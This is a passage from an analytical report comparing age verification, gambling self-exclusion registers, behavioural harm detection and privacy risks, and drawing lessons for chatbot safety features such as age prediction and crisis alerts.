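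The fall in visits shows that the checks changed some people's behaviour, but not whether those people were minors, because traffic counts don't record age. Suppose a site had 100 visits before the law, ten of them by minors, and 60 afterwards. The 40 missing visits could all have been by adults who didn't want to show ID, in which case the law protected no children. The total would also be 60 if the law had stopped all ten visits by minors and 30 by adults.

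The measured fall may also be larger than the real one. When someone in Leeds uses a VPN that exits in Amsterdam, the visit can be counted as Dutch instead of British. If 15 of the 40 missing visits in the example had moved in this way, the real decline would be 25%. Other visitors may have moved to sites that ignore the law, which have no age check and may have worse content. Counts that cover only the best-known sites, which are often the most likely to comply, would record those moves as a reduction in viewing.

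The VPN figures are similarly ambiguous. A rise of 1,000% means eleven times as many subscriptions, but that could still be a small number if the provider started with few customers. Determined teenagers and adults worried about privacy both have reason to use a VPN, and sales figures don't distinguish between them. Search data, another common source for studies of these laws, have the same problem. A surge in searches for VPNs shows more interest in them, but not how old the searchers are or whether they went on to visit a pornography site.

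The greatest benefit of age checks may be preventing young children from opening pornography sites by accident, which traffic data are especially poor at measuring. A ten-year-old who follows a link to such a site by mistake is unlikely to install a VPN to get past the check. Blocking that visit might matter more than blocking one of many by a determined 17-year-old, but each counts as one visit in the data. To find out whether the law helped, researchers would have to ask children what they had seen before and after it took effect, as eSafety asked about social media, or monitor a sample of children's devices with permission.

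### Whether Australia has really tested an age limit

People draw opposite lessons from the Australian results. Amrit Kaur Purba, in a commentary quoted by Psychiatric News, wrote that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one". If so, the age limit itself remains untested, because companies barely applied it. Alan Woodward, the cybersecurity professor who criticised Britain's pilot, concluded in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association* that "a simple ban is ineffective".

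Companies could probably have done much more. Half of the children who kept accounts said a platform had never asked them to verify their age, and neither asking nor limiting the number of attempts requires a scientific advance. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, two thirds of the under-16s who still used restricted platforms had met an age check, but the most common type just asked them to state their age.

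Checking everyone's age would not be enough if the checks were poor. In Pureprofile's survey, only 31% of children had had their face scanned to check their age, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. Some may have needed several attempts, and a commercial survey is not conclusive, but the result suggests that using the same checks more widely would leave many children with accounts.

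A rough calculation combines the two problems. After three months, 42% of children had an account, and about half of these, or 21% of all children, said that a platform had not asked their age. If companies had checked all of these children and half had passed, account ownership would have fallen to about 32%. If only one in ten had passed, it would have fallen to about 23%. Both estimates are probably optimistic, because they assume that a child who failed lost every account and didn't open another. Even so, on these figures, strict application could have at least doubled the law's effect on account ownership, but nearly a quarter of children would still have had accounts.

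The Australian government has defended the ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison is partly reasonable, because a drinking age can be worth having even though some teenagers drink. The change in children's beliefs about their peers suggests that the ban may also influence what seems normal. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because many platforms in Australia never asked users for ID, which a shop can do at every sale.

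The weak application was also predictable. A social media company that removes a 14-year-old loses a user, and one that asks every adult for a selfie or ID annoys millions more. The regulator has to gather enough evidence to convince a court that a company's steps were not reasonable. Other countries that leave the method to companies will probably get similar results, at least until a court imposes a large fine. Australia has tested the kind of age limit that a government is most likely to get in the first year, which is not a strictly enforced one.

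Chatbot companies have somewhat different incentives. OpenAI can apply ChatGPT's age gate without losing the user, because suspected minors get the teen version. Anthropic loses the user when it closes a minor's Claude account, but it may be more willing to enforce this rule because it chose the rule itself.

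## Self-exclusion and behavioural detection in gambling

Most social media companies in Australia did not know who their users were, but licensed gambling companies do, partly because laws against money laundering require them to verify each customer's identity. A regulator can therefore have a named person barred from every licensed site for a reason other than age. The companies also record every deposit and bet, so they can look for behaviour that suggests harm. Gambling therefore provides evidence on both barring users and detecting harm among adults whose problems develop slowly, the case that age gates and crisis classifiers handle worst.

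In gambling, the user-level gate is self-exclusion, which gamblers usually have to request themselves. Carran's *Online Self-Exclusion* (2025) describes it as the industry's oldest social responsibility tool. Operators originally ran their own schemes, but over the past decade several countries have set up national registers that cover every licensed operator. Exclusions can last from 24 hours to a lifetime, and some countries also allow relatives or operators to exclude a gambler. Carran warns that evidence on which of these rules work is very limited.

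### How a register recognises an excluded gambler

Australia's register, BetStop, opened in August 2023 and covers nearly 200 companies that take bets online or by phone. Gamblers can exclude themselves for any period from three months to life. According to *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025), a gambler registers by confirming an email address and phone number, then entering a name, date of birth and address, which a government service checks against a document such as a driving licence. Betting companies send their customers' details to the register's operator, which tells them about any matches. A company must then refuse the person's bets, close their accounts, return any balance and stop sending them marketing.

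Matches can fail because betting companies often hold less information than the register. A company needs only a customer's name and either their address or their date of birth, and many accept a preferred name. Someone who registered as Jonathan might still be able to bet as Jon using an old address. Fuzzy matching, which links records that are similar but not identical, catches some of these cases. Looser matching would catch more, but would also block more customers whose details merely resemble those of someone on the register.

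Some people evade the register deliberately. One excluded gambler lost more than A$70,000 after signing up with a different first name, email address and phone number. Others bet through a partner's account or ask a friend to place the bet. Nobody knows how common this is. The regulator receives 20 to 30 complaints a month about deliberate circumvention, but people who get round their own exclusion have little reason to report it.

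Some betting companies would prefer the register to notify them whenever someone joins. Eccles rejects this because it would mean regularly sending a list of self-excluded people to almost 200 companies, some with weak technical systems. The current arrangement, in which companies check the register themselves, protects privacy better, but companies pay more the more often they check. A company can therefore save money by checking less often, though it risks a penalty if it accepts a bet from an excluded person.

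### What BetStop's users report

By December 2025, 53,308 people had joined BetStop and 34,266 of them were still excluded. Only a third of Australians who had bet in the past year knew about it.

*National Self-exclusion Register research* (2025), commissioned by Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, surveyed 381 current and former users of the register. Of those who had previously bet online or by phone on sports or racing, 81% said they had stopped completely while on the register, and another 15% said they had cut down. Across all respondents, 78% said their quality of life had improved.

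Self-exclusion should prevent online betting with any licensed company, so people who only cut down are a sign of leakage. At least 56 respondents were still betting online or by phone, presumably through offshore sites, other people's accounts or failures to match them to the exclusion register. Most of them (83%) were spending less than before.

Some respondents gambled more in other ways after joining BetStop. A quarter of those who already bet in person did so more often, although 63% cut down or stopped. Among existing players of online casino games, which BetStop doesn't cover, 13% played more and 80% cut down or stopped. In later interviews with people who had switched to other kinds of gambling, most still felt better off. Going to a betting shop with cash takes more effort than betting on a phone, which is always within reach.

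These results probably overstate how well the register works. Invitations went only to the roughly one-third of registrants who had agreed to research, and only 3% of those invited replied. The researchers weighted the answers by age and location, but that can't correct for differences in motivation. About 10% of BetStop's active users have named a support person, who is told when an exclusion is about to end, compared with 24% of survey respondents, which suggests that the people who replied were unusually committed.

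The survey also underrepresented people who had left self-exclusion. Former users made up 11% of the sample but more than a third of everyone who had joined by December 2025, and they are the most likely to be gambling again. One told interviewers that they got a reminder that their exclusion was about to end, waited for that day and went straight back to the betting sites.

### Britain's separate schemes

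Britain's online register, Gamstop, has covered all licensed operators since April 2020. Betting shops, casinos, bingo halls and arcades have separate schemes. Ipsos MORI's *Process and Impact Evaluation of the Multi-Operator Self-Exclusion Schemes* (2020) found that only 18% of the public had heard of any scheme covering several operators. About 15% of at-risk gamblers had ever excluded themselves, compared with 5% of all gamblers. Staff rarely told people who joined one scheme about the others, so someone barred from every casino might switch to betting online.

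That study examined how the schemes were run and did not try to measure their effect on gambling. A follow-up nearly three years later relied on 30 interviews, according to SBC News (2023). That is enough to learn about people's experiences but not to estimate an effect.

Gamstop has also commissioned two larger evaluations. Clifford, Theobald and Arora (2021), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the national online self-exclusion scheme*, surveyed about 1,700 users, of whom 82% said they had stopped or reduced their gambling and 10% said they had used unlicensed sites. Focus Gaming News' *10% of Gamstop users turn to unlicensed operators during self-exclusion* breaks down the 471 respondents who were still gambling. More of them gambled legally in person (about 300) than on unlicensed sites (about 200).

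The second evaluation, by the research company Ipsos, surveyed more than 4,600 users in 2024. Three quarters had stopped gambling online and almost half had stopped gambling altogether, according to SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025). About 8% had used unlicensed sites.

In a survey of 100 people who used black-market sites, 67% were using them to get round Gamstop. Gamstop considers that sample too small to show the scale of the problem. The 67% is also not directly comparable with the 8%, because it is a share of illegal sites' customers, whereas the 8% is the share of excluded people who use illegal sites. With 614,738 people on the register in mid-2026, 8% would be about 49,000 people, who could easily make up most of an illegal casino's customers.

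Illegal sites seek out people who have excluded themselves. Some of these people told researchers for the Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* that they searched for sites "not on GAMSTOP" and then received a stream of calls and emails. One woman had changed her phone number several times but was still contacted. Because a register that works well on licensed sites leaves people with few other places to gamble online, it can also make them a target for unlicensed sites.

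### When operators let excluded players in

Registers depend on operators to act on a match. Eccles found several serious breaches by Australian betting companies, though he expects compliance to improve. Some people received marketing while excluded, including notifications from betting apps they had not deleted. In the ACMA survey, a quarter of respondents said BetStop was only somewhat effective, or not effective, at stopping marketing emails. Some of them had wrongly expected the register to stop all gambling advertising.

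Delays in closing accounts matter because people often exclude themselves just after a heavy loss, and a determined gambler can lose a lot in a day. Among respondents who said BetStop had closed their existing accounts effectively, 76% said it had done so within a day.

### Did the register make people stop?

People who exclude themselves already want to gamble less, so many would have cut down without a register. In the 2021 Gamstop survey, 56% of respondents had joined to stop gambling online and another 20% to stop gambling altogether. The register therefore accounts for only part of the fall in gambling that the survey found.

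The timing of registrations adds to the problem. Gamstop (2024) published a summary of the Ipsos evaluation, and its more recent data show that registrations fell while England were playing in the 2026 World Cup and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day. People seem to join when their gambling is unusually bad or its consequences have just become clear. Someone at their worst will often improve somewhat anyway (regression to the mean), and before-and-after comparisons include that improvement in the register's apparent benefit.

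The same objection applies to evidence that combining protections works better. GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) examines a British programme that combines counselling, the Gamstop register and Gamban, software that blocks gambling sites on a person's devices. Users reported the best results when they used all three. A plausible reason is that the tools cover each other's gaps, since Gamban can block sites that Gamstop doesn't cover. But people willing to use all three are probably also the most determined to stop.

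Researchers can't ethically refuse to exclude someone who asks, but they could randomly choose which at-risk gamblers receive a personal invitation to join the register. If the invitation affected gambling only by getting more people to join, they could use the difference between the groups to estimate how the register affected people who joined because they were invited. They might also compare people whose exclusion took effect immediately with people whose exclusion failed because a misspelt name prevented a match. They would learn little from either design about people who never want to exclude themselves, who may need protection most.

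Even so, the case for registers is reasonably good. They directly block access to every licensed site, and many users say this is what made their decision stick. Of the BetStop respondents who had also used other kinds of support, 60% rated the register the most effective. The surveys are much better evidence that registers help some people keep to a decision than that they cause 80% or 90% of users to cut down.

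### How operators score behaviour

Behavioural detection can reach gamblers who have not asked for help. A typical system combines measurements of an account's history into a risk score. The pattern of deposits matters as well as the total, since five small deposits in an hour may be more worrying than one large one. Loss-chasing, or betting more to win back lost money, can appear as a new deposit or a larger stake soon after a loss. Long sessions, especially at night, may suggest someone is struggling to stop. A failed payment may mean the gambler has run out of money.

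None of these signs is conclusive. A failed payment may just mean that a card has expired, and a wealthy customer can lose thousands without harm. A machine-learning model therefore learns from past customers which combinations of signs tend to go with a particular outcome. That outcome, called the label, determines what the model's score means.

*Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* used a fairly direct label, players' own answers to the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a nine-item questionnaire. It trained two kinds of model on the account data of 945 online casino players who had answered it. Of these players, 248 (26%) scored 8 or more, which indicates probable problem gambling. The label covers effects beyond the account, such as stress and poor health, but it depends on players being honest with themselves and with the researchers.

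The high share of problem gamblers also raises predictive value. If a model found 80% of problem gamblers and wrongly flagged 20% of other players, 58% of its flags would be correct in a group like this one. On a site where 3% of customers were problem gamblers, only 11% would be correct.

Other models predict whether a customer will self-exclude. *Integration of artificial intelligence-based solutions into electronic gaming machines for responsible gambling*, a 2026 paper on South Africa, cites several of these as evidence that machine learning can identify problem gamblers. Self-exclusion is a convenient label because operators already record it for every customer. But it measures a decision to seek help, which depends on awareness, motivation and personality as well as harm.

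Two surveys give a rough idea of how much self-exclusion and problem gambling overlap. In the Gambling Commission's research, only 38% of online gamblers who scored 8 or more on the index had ever joined Gamstop. In the BetStop survey, 55% of respondents were problem gamblers, 14% were at moderate risk, and the rest were at lower risk. Some had joined mainly to stop marketing messages, and 13% had not bet online or by phone in the year before they joined. If the 38% and 55% figures applied to one site, a model that predicted self-exclusion perfectly would miss 62% of problem gamblers, and 45% of the people it flagged would not be problem gamblers. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different countries and kinds of sample, but a model that predicts self-exclusion very accurately could still be a poor detector of harm.

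Such a model could also overlook the people who most need contact. Problem gamblers who have never considered stopping would count as negative examples in its training data, so it would learn to give similar customers low scores.

### Phoning the biggest losers

A risk score is useful only if the operator can respond to it in a way that helps the customer. The best evidence on this comes from a Swedish-led trial at Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. Jonsson and colleagues selected customers from the 0.5% who spent the most in a year and put them in groups of three similar people. They randomly assigned one person in each group to receive a phone call, one to receive a letter and one to receive no contact, with 1,003 people in each arm.

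The calls encouraged customers to reflect on their gambling and helped them act if they wanted to. The researchers measured theoretical loss, the amount a customer would lose on average given their bets and the odds of each game, so that a lucky month isn't mistaken for gambling less. The 12-week results below come from *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* and the 12-month results from *Reaching Out to Big Losers*.

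| Contact | Fall in theoretical loss, 12 weeks | Fall in theoretical loss, 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 29% | 30% |
| Letter | 15% | 13% |
| None | 3% | 7% |

The phone call had a large and lasting effect for such a brief intervention. After a year, theoretical loss had fallen by 23 percentage points more in the phone group than in the group with no contact. More people in the phone group had also lowered their own loss limits. The letter group's theoretical loss had fallen by only 6 points more than the no-contact group's, but letters are cheap to send.

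Losses fell by 7% among customers who were not contacted, but an operator that had phoned everyone would probably have credited the calls with the full 30% reduction. None of the self-exclusion surveys has a similar comparison group, so it is impossible to know how much of the reported change would have happened anyway.

The effect may be smaller than it appears, because *Reaching Out to Big Losers* charts 12-month results for only the 596 of 1,003 matched groups in which the intervention went as planned. If the 30% comes from those groups, and people who never took the call gained nothing, the advantage across everyone assigned to a call would be closer to 14 percentage points than 23.

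The other reason is displacement. *Responsible Gambling Telephone Intervention to High-Risk Gamblers by a State-Owned Gambling Operator* (Håkansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) points out that people may keep gambling with a different company after a call. The operator's records would then show a success although the person was no better off. Norsk Tipping may be less exposed to this than a company in a crowded market, where gamblers can easily switch to a competitor's site. The paper describes a plan for a similar intervention at Sweden's state-owned operator. A related Swedish paper, *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, notes that few studies exist and that the Norwegian findings need to be replicated elsewhere.

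Norsk Tipping could find these customers by ranking accounts by annual spending, so the trial also didn't test a sophisticated algorithm. The benefit came from what happened after detection, as it did in Koko's trial.

### Britain's financial risk checks

Spending is a crude sign of harm because it doesn't show what a person can afford. Britain's Gambling Commission plans to address this with financial risk assessments. When a customer's net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) pass a threshold, the operator will ask a credit reference agency for signs of financial trouble. The thresholds below come from *Gambling Commission confirms phased financial risk assessments launch* (Evans, 2026).

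| Stage | Customers aged 25 and over | Customers under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, largest operators only | £5,000 in 24 hours | £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Full operation | £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

About 0.5% of customers pass the £5,000 threshold. The lower first-stage threshold also applies to some other high-risk groups.

The checks combine the two methods. Behaviour triggers the check, as with a classifier, but the agency then assesses the person, and the result can continue to apply to them for some time. Under the lighter financial vulnerability checks already in force, a result stays valid for six months. Most operators that responded to the regulator found those lighter checks useful for tailoring their contact with customers, according to Focus Gaming News' *Financial checks caused no unintended consequences for most operators,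 Gambling Commission says*. This is some evidence that the information is useful to operators, but not that the checks reduce harm to customers.

The Gambling Commission's pilot of the new assessments mainly tested how often an agency could complete one without asking the customer for anything, which the Commission calls "frictionless". The Commission reports that about 5% of assessments in the first stage were not frictionless, 4% because the agency could not identify the customer and 1% because the operator had supplied faulty data. The government had expected 20%. The second stage involved about 1.7 million checks on 860,000 accounts, and 97% of them were frictionless, according to Racing Post's *Inconsistent results continue to plague Gambling Commission frictionless checks pilot*.

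The share of all customers who face friction is much smaller, because most never reach a threshold. If 0.5% of customers are checked and 3% of those checks fail, about 15 in every 100,000 customers would have to do something extra. AlienWP, a minor news site, reports 0.1% of active accounts, or 100 per 100,000, compared with an original estimate of 0.6%. Both figures are consistent with checks on about 3% of accounts, which is plausible under the lower thresholds planned for full operation.

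This burden is very low, but a frictionless check may still be inaccurate. Credit agencies sometimes gave different results for the same customer, so whether a customer passed could depend on which agency the operator used. The regulator was still looking for ways to reduce these inconsistencies after the second stage. Because the pilot didn't run in a live environment, no customer was turned away over a result. It therefore can't show how people would react to a restriction, or whether some would move to illegal sites.

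There is some evidence that customers who reach the thresholds are more likely to be in financial difficulty. Focus Gaming News' *British Gambling Commission hails better-than-expected results in financial risk assessment pilot* reports that, depending on the operator, customers in the pilot were two to five times as likely to have defaulted on a debt in the past year as the comparison populations. But if 2% of the comparison population had a recent default, for example, then 4% to 10% of the pilot group would have one and at least 90% would not. This is a good reason to follow up the threshold with a credit check instead of restricting everyone who reaches it.

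Credit records will also miss some harm. In the study of 945 casino players, 35% of the problem gamblers said they had never borrowed money or sold anything to gamble. They could be losing sleep, savings or a marriage without it showing in their credit records.

Incomplete or inaccurate details collected at sign-up were a key reason why agencies could not match some customers, according to *Gambling Commission warns poor ID checks undermined FRA pilot scheme* (Evans, 2026). BetStop has the same weakness, although both systems operate in an industry that must verify identity by law. In November, the regulator still planned to confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*).

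### Which lessons carry over to chatbots

Gambling companies can detect harm more easily than chatbot companies because customer accounts record much of it as deposits and losses, each with an amount and a time. Emotional dependence on a chatbot leaves no equivalent record. Hours of use are the nearest measure, but a programmer and a lonely person may both spend six hours a day with the same product. Spending might be informative on companion apps that sell extra messages or features, but many people use chatbots for free. The accuracy of gambling algorithms is therefore a poor guide to how well a chatbot company could detect dependence.

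The warning about labels applies fully to chatbots. A chatbot company might train a model on users who click a helpline link or turn on a break reminder, because it has those records. The model would learn to find people who accept help, rather than people who are being harmed. To find the second group, the company would need something closer to the gambling questionnaire, such as a survey of consenting users about their sleep, relationships and ability to stop.

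The Norwegian trial gives some support for human contact, since a phone call worked much better than a letter, and a banner is more like the letter. But Norsk Tipping was contacting identified customers about their spending, and a call from a chatbot company about someone's private conversations would be far more intrusive. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact may be more acceptable because users choose in advance who will hear from the company. It covers serious self-harm concerns but not gradual dependence, so a similar feature could be offered to people who fear they are using a chatbot too much.

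A national self-exclusion register would be much harder to justify for chatbots than for gambling. Gambling companies would have to verify their customers' identities even if BetStop didn't exist, so the register only adds a check against its records. Chatbot companies would first have to identify all their users, including the vast majority who would never join the register.

People would probably also get around a self-exclusion scheme for chatbots more often than they get around Gamstop. Even with licensing, verified identities and payments that banks can block, 8% to 10% of surveyed Gamstop users turned to unlicensed sites. A person excluded from the main chatbots could use a foreign service or run a free model on their own computer, without making a deposit that a bank could block. But someone attached to a particular companion character may not see another chatbot as a substitute, so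 a smaller share might switch than the number of alternatives suggests.

A lock within one company's products seems more promising, and no major chatbot appears to offer a strong one. Users could bar themselves from romantic role-play, or from using the chatbot at night, for a period they chose. BetStop's users valued that it was quick to join, because their resolve might not last long, and slow to leave. Only 2% of survey respondents had cancelled early, and some said they would have left if it had been easy. The company wouldn't need users' legal names, but it would have to apply the lock across all its apps so that users couldn't switch to another.

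Such a lock would suit recurring habits that people recognise in themselves. It would do little in a sudden suicidal crisis, and a full lock could cut someone off from a source of support, so crisis help should remain available. Users could get round it by opening another account with a new email address, which makes it much weaker than BetStop. It may still be of some use, since some BetStop users knew ways round their exclusion and still found that the extra effort helped them stop.

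## Privacy breaches, wrongly restricted adults and legal cases

Gambling companies already hold proof of their customers' identities, but most chatbot companies would have to start collecting it. Accuracy tests do not measure what happens when someone steals that proof, what a wrongly restricted adult must do to get an account back, or how people react to learning that a stranger may read their conversations. Breach notices, complaints and legal documents provide some evidence on these problems, though they are better at showing what can go wrong than how often it does.

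### Stolen identity documents

In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had broken into the systems of 5CA, a company that handled some of its customer support. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the intruder may have obtained government-ID photos of about 70,000 users. 5CA used the photos to review appeals about users' ages.

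The people whose IDs were at risk had therefore disputed a decision about their age, and many were presumably adults whom Discord had wrongly treated as minors. Wrongly restricting adults can thus also put their privacy at risk, because it gives them a reason to send in a passport. 5CA was a support contractor, so a specialist age-checking company's promise to delete its images would not have covered the copies that 5CA held.

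A much larger theft, from IDScan, came to light in September 2026. The company checks IDs for businesses such as entertainment venues, car rental firms and cannabis shops. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a dark-web marketplace was selling access to 153 million American and Canadian licences, 10 million identity cards and at least 579,000 medical cards.

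IDScan's preliminary estimate is much lower, at 13 to 15 million people (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) gives a figure of 13 million from a breach filing. The estimates could be consistent if IDScan had stored about ten or twelve scans of each person, which is possible for regular customers of a bar. But IDScan has not explained how it reached its number.

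The IDScan theft shows the risk of storing ID scans. The company kept scans in its cloud to help verify the same person's ID next time, and the hackers had access from 1 April to 2 September. A chatbot company that needs to establish only once that someone is an adult has little reason to keep the document. The theft is not evidence about the security of Persona or Yoti, which check ages for ChatGPT and Claude, because IDScan's clients check people at doors and counters.

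If an age-checking company received the same number of documents every day for three years and never deleted them, a thief who copied its files once would get 1,095 days' worth. If it deleted documents after seven days, the thief would get less than 1% of that. Deletion is less effective against an intruder who stays. Over the 154 days of the IDScan breach, a thief who copied new documents as they arrived would get 161 days' worth with seven-day deletion and 1,249 without it, so deletion would still prevent 87% of the loss.

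Persona promises to delete ChatGPT users' images within seven days, and Fortune (2026) reports the same maximum for a small test that Discord ran with Persona. Users have to take such promises largely on trust, and they can't replace a stolen face image or date of birth as they could a card number. In November 2026, six members of Congress wrote to several identity-verification companies to ask how they manage and protect sensitive data (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*).

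The design of a gate also affects how many documents it collects. In the worked example with 1,000,000 users, requiring ID from every adult would mean collecting 900,000 documents. A gate that predicts age and asks for proof only when adults contest the result would collect at most 45,000 from adults, or 95% fewer, but the company would have to profile all million users. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, OpenAI called its plan to require ID in some cases "a privacy compromise for adults" but said it was worthwhile.

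Citizen Digital's *Meta's teen safety deal runs into an unsolved problem* describes a different compromise proposed by France, a "double-blind" system that relies on a trusted third party. The website receives only confirmation that a visitor is old enough, and the third party does not learn which website the person is visiting. A thief could not then connect a stolen document to a chatbot account, but someone would still have to examine the document.

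### Adults in ChatGPT's teen mode

Soon after OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026, adults complained that ChatGPT had put them in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes "more than a few" such subscribers. It suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about subjects popular with teenagers may cause the mistake, even for people who have long paid for the most expensive plan. One Reddit user threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

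These complaints are weak evidence of how many adults are wrongly restricted, because angry users are more likely to post than users who verified their age in a minute and forgot about it, and TechRadar gives no count. They are better evidence of what people object to. Many disliked having to give personal details to correct somebody else's error more than they disliked the extra step.

According to OpenAI, adults whom an updated age prediction moved from the adult version to the teen version can verify their age at any time to switch back. Other adults in the teen version have to check whether verification is available for their account. OpenAI also warns that a fault in its mobile apps shows the option to people who cannot use it, so the least frustrating way to check is to open the verification page in a web browser.

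People without a passport or driving licence may still be able to verify through Persona, which also accepts residency permits and employment authorisation cards. Persona lets people cover the document number. In some countries a live selfie may be enough, but in Italy Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID.

Wrongly restricted adults are worst off if they look young and have no accepted document. Suppose that 30% of the 45,000 in the example fail a selfie check, and 5% have no ID. If the two problems are unrelated, 675 people, a small share of the million users, have no way to lift the restriction. The true number would probably be higher, because an 18-year-old is more likely than a 40-year-old to look underage and to lack a driving licence.

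On ChatGPT, these people still have the teen version, which carries no ads, but on Claude they would lose the account.

### The adult mode that OpenAI postponed

OpenAI had planned to offer adults an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversation, in return for age checks. In March 2026, it put the project on hold indefinitely. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, employees and investors had raised concerns, and the company's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the plan. In early September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date.

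The age gate was part of the problem. According to The Decoder, 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. If the system mistook 12% of them for adults, as reported, 12 million minors could have been eligible for erotic chat. An age gate has to be more accurate the more a company relaxes its rules for adults. An error rate that is tolerable when the adult version is only somewhat less cautious may be unacceptable when that version includes sexual content.

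Better age checks would not have answered every objection to an adult mode. One adviser warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". That danger also applies to a lonely 40-year-old who passes an age check, so an adult mode would need good conversation-level protection as well as reliable age checks. Meanwhile, adults have had the inconvenience of age prediction without getting an adult mode.

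### Who hears about a flagged conversation

A crisis classifier doesn't need a user's passport, but it can reveal more intimate information, such as that the user may be in crisis. How much privacy the user loses depends on what happens after the classifier flags a conversation. The table compares the chatbot protections with the alerts that Meta must send under its settlement with the states.

| Protection | Who may be told | What they learn |
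|---|---|---|
| Claude's crisis banner | Nobody else | Nothing |
| ChatGPT's helpline message | Nobody else | Nothing |
| ChatGPT's parental alert | A linked parent, after staff review | The type of concern |
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | An adult the user chose, after staff review | That there may be a serious safety concern |
| Instagram and Facebook supervision | A linked parent | That the teenager has repeatedly searched for terms about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders |

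With the two ChatGPT alerts, human reviewers at OpenAI see sensitive material before any friend or parent hears about it. The user loses privacy, but the review also prevents some false alarms from reaching and frightening families.

Trusted Contact has the strongest claim to consent, because the user chooses who will be alerted and is warned first. A teenager who agreed to link accounts a year ago may have had little choice, and may have thought little about it since. Meta's supervision goes well beyond crises, since parents also get the usernames of everyone messaging the teenager and a daily notice of any adult who has exchanged direct messages with them for the first time.

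OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, though its reviewers might refer imminent threats to other people. The following month, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* described a different rule for users the company identifies as minors, under which it might involve law enforcement in rare cases of acute distress. An adult whom the system mistakes for a 16-year-old could, at least in principle, come under that rule during a crisis, so wrongly restricting an adult may be more serious than a few blocked role-plays would suggest.

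### Whether alerts stop people from confiding

Some people may stop telling a chatbot the truth if they know it may alert someone. Koko's trial makes this plausible, because some users may have denied being in crisis for fear of the consequences. But the trial doesn't show how large the effect is for chatbots, and there is little direct evidence on that.

A simple calculation shows how much deterrence an alert could cause before it did more harm than good. Let *r* be the average benefit of the chatbot's ordinary reply to someone who confides in it, and *a* the extra benefit of an alert. If a share *d* of these people keep quiet because of the alerts, they lose both benefits. Alerts still help overall if

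*d* < *a* ÷ (*r* + *a*)

If an alert does as much good as the chatbot's reply, the policy helps on balance if fewer than half of these people stop confiding. If an alert does only a quarter as much good, the policy helps only if fewer than 20% stop. Frightening people away therefore does more harm when the chatbot replies well.

The average also hides large differences between families, and *a* may be negative for a teenager with a violent parent. EFF (2026) similarly thinks Meta's supervision tools may work for young people with safe relationships at home but not for those without them. Meta also cannot reliably tell whether a supervising adult is the teenager's parent. Letting teenagers choose another trusted adult would avoid some of this harm, though some parents would object.

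A helpline banner that no one else is told about should deter far fewer people, which is another reason to use the classifier's weaker flags only to change what the user sees.

### One check compared with continuous scanning

An ID check exposes a document briefly, and once a user passes it, OpenAI stops predicting the account holder's age. A crisis classifier has no equivalent end point, so ChatGPT keeps scanning for distress after users prove their age.

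Scanning conversations creates records about them, such as risk scores, reviewers' decisions and safety summaries. It doesn't necessarily create a new copy of the conversations, since chatbots usually store them anyway so that users can return to them. The records can last much longer than an ID image. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's published retention rules allowed it to keep conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Those rules concerned misuse, not the crisis banner.

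The possible harms also differ. A thief can use a driving licence to impersonate its owner at a bank, while someone with a record of a person's suicidal thoughts could blackmail them or embarrass them in a custody dispute. The incidents above concern documents, so they can't show which method's breaches do more harm. The best protection for both methods is to store less data, since they can work without a lasting record that a banner appeared or a lasting copy of an ID.

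### What the Meta judgment requires

The most detailed legal rules for an age gate come from a social media case. In 2023, a coalition of states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by young people, illegally collected data from children under 13 and misled families about the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. Meta will pay up to $17.2 billion over ten years.

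The judgment gives teenagers a default limit of two hours a day and blocks most use between midnight and 6am. Meta has to know who is a teenager to apply these limits, so the judgment also caps the missed-minor rate, which it calls the false positive rate. EFF reproduces the caps:

| Type of age check | Deadline | Ages 16 to 17 | Ages 13 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercially available | One year | 10% | 3% |
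| Meta's own | One year | 14% | 7% |
| Meta's own | Two years | 10% | 5% |

The judgment sets no cap on the restricted-adult rate. Judging by the US government tests, Yoti's face-estimation algorithm with a threshold of 25 would comfortably meet the commercial limits while turning away about 91% of 18-year-olds, and Meta could do the same without breaching the caps. Adults can appeal, and Meta must decide promptly and explain its decision, but a right of appeal gives Meta much less reason to avoid wrongly restricting adults than a numerical limit would.

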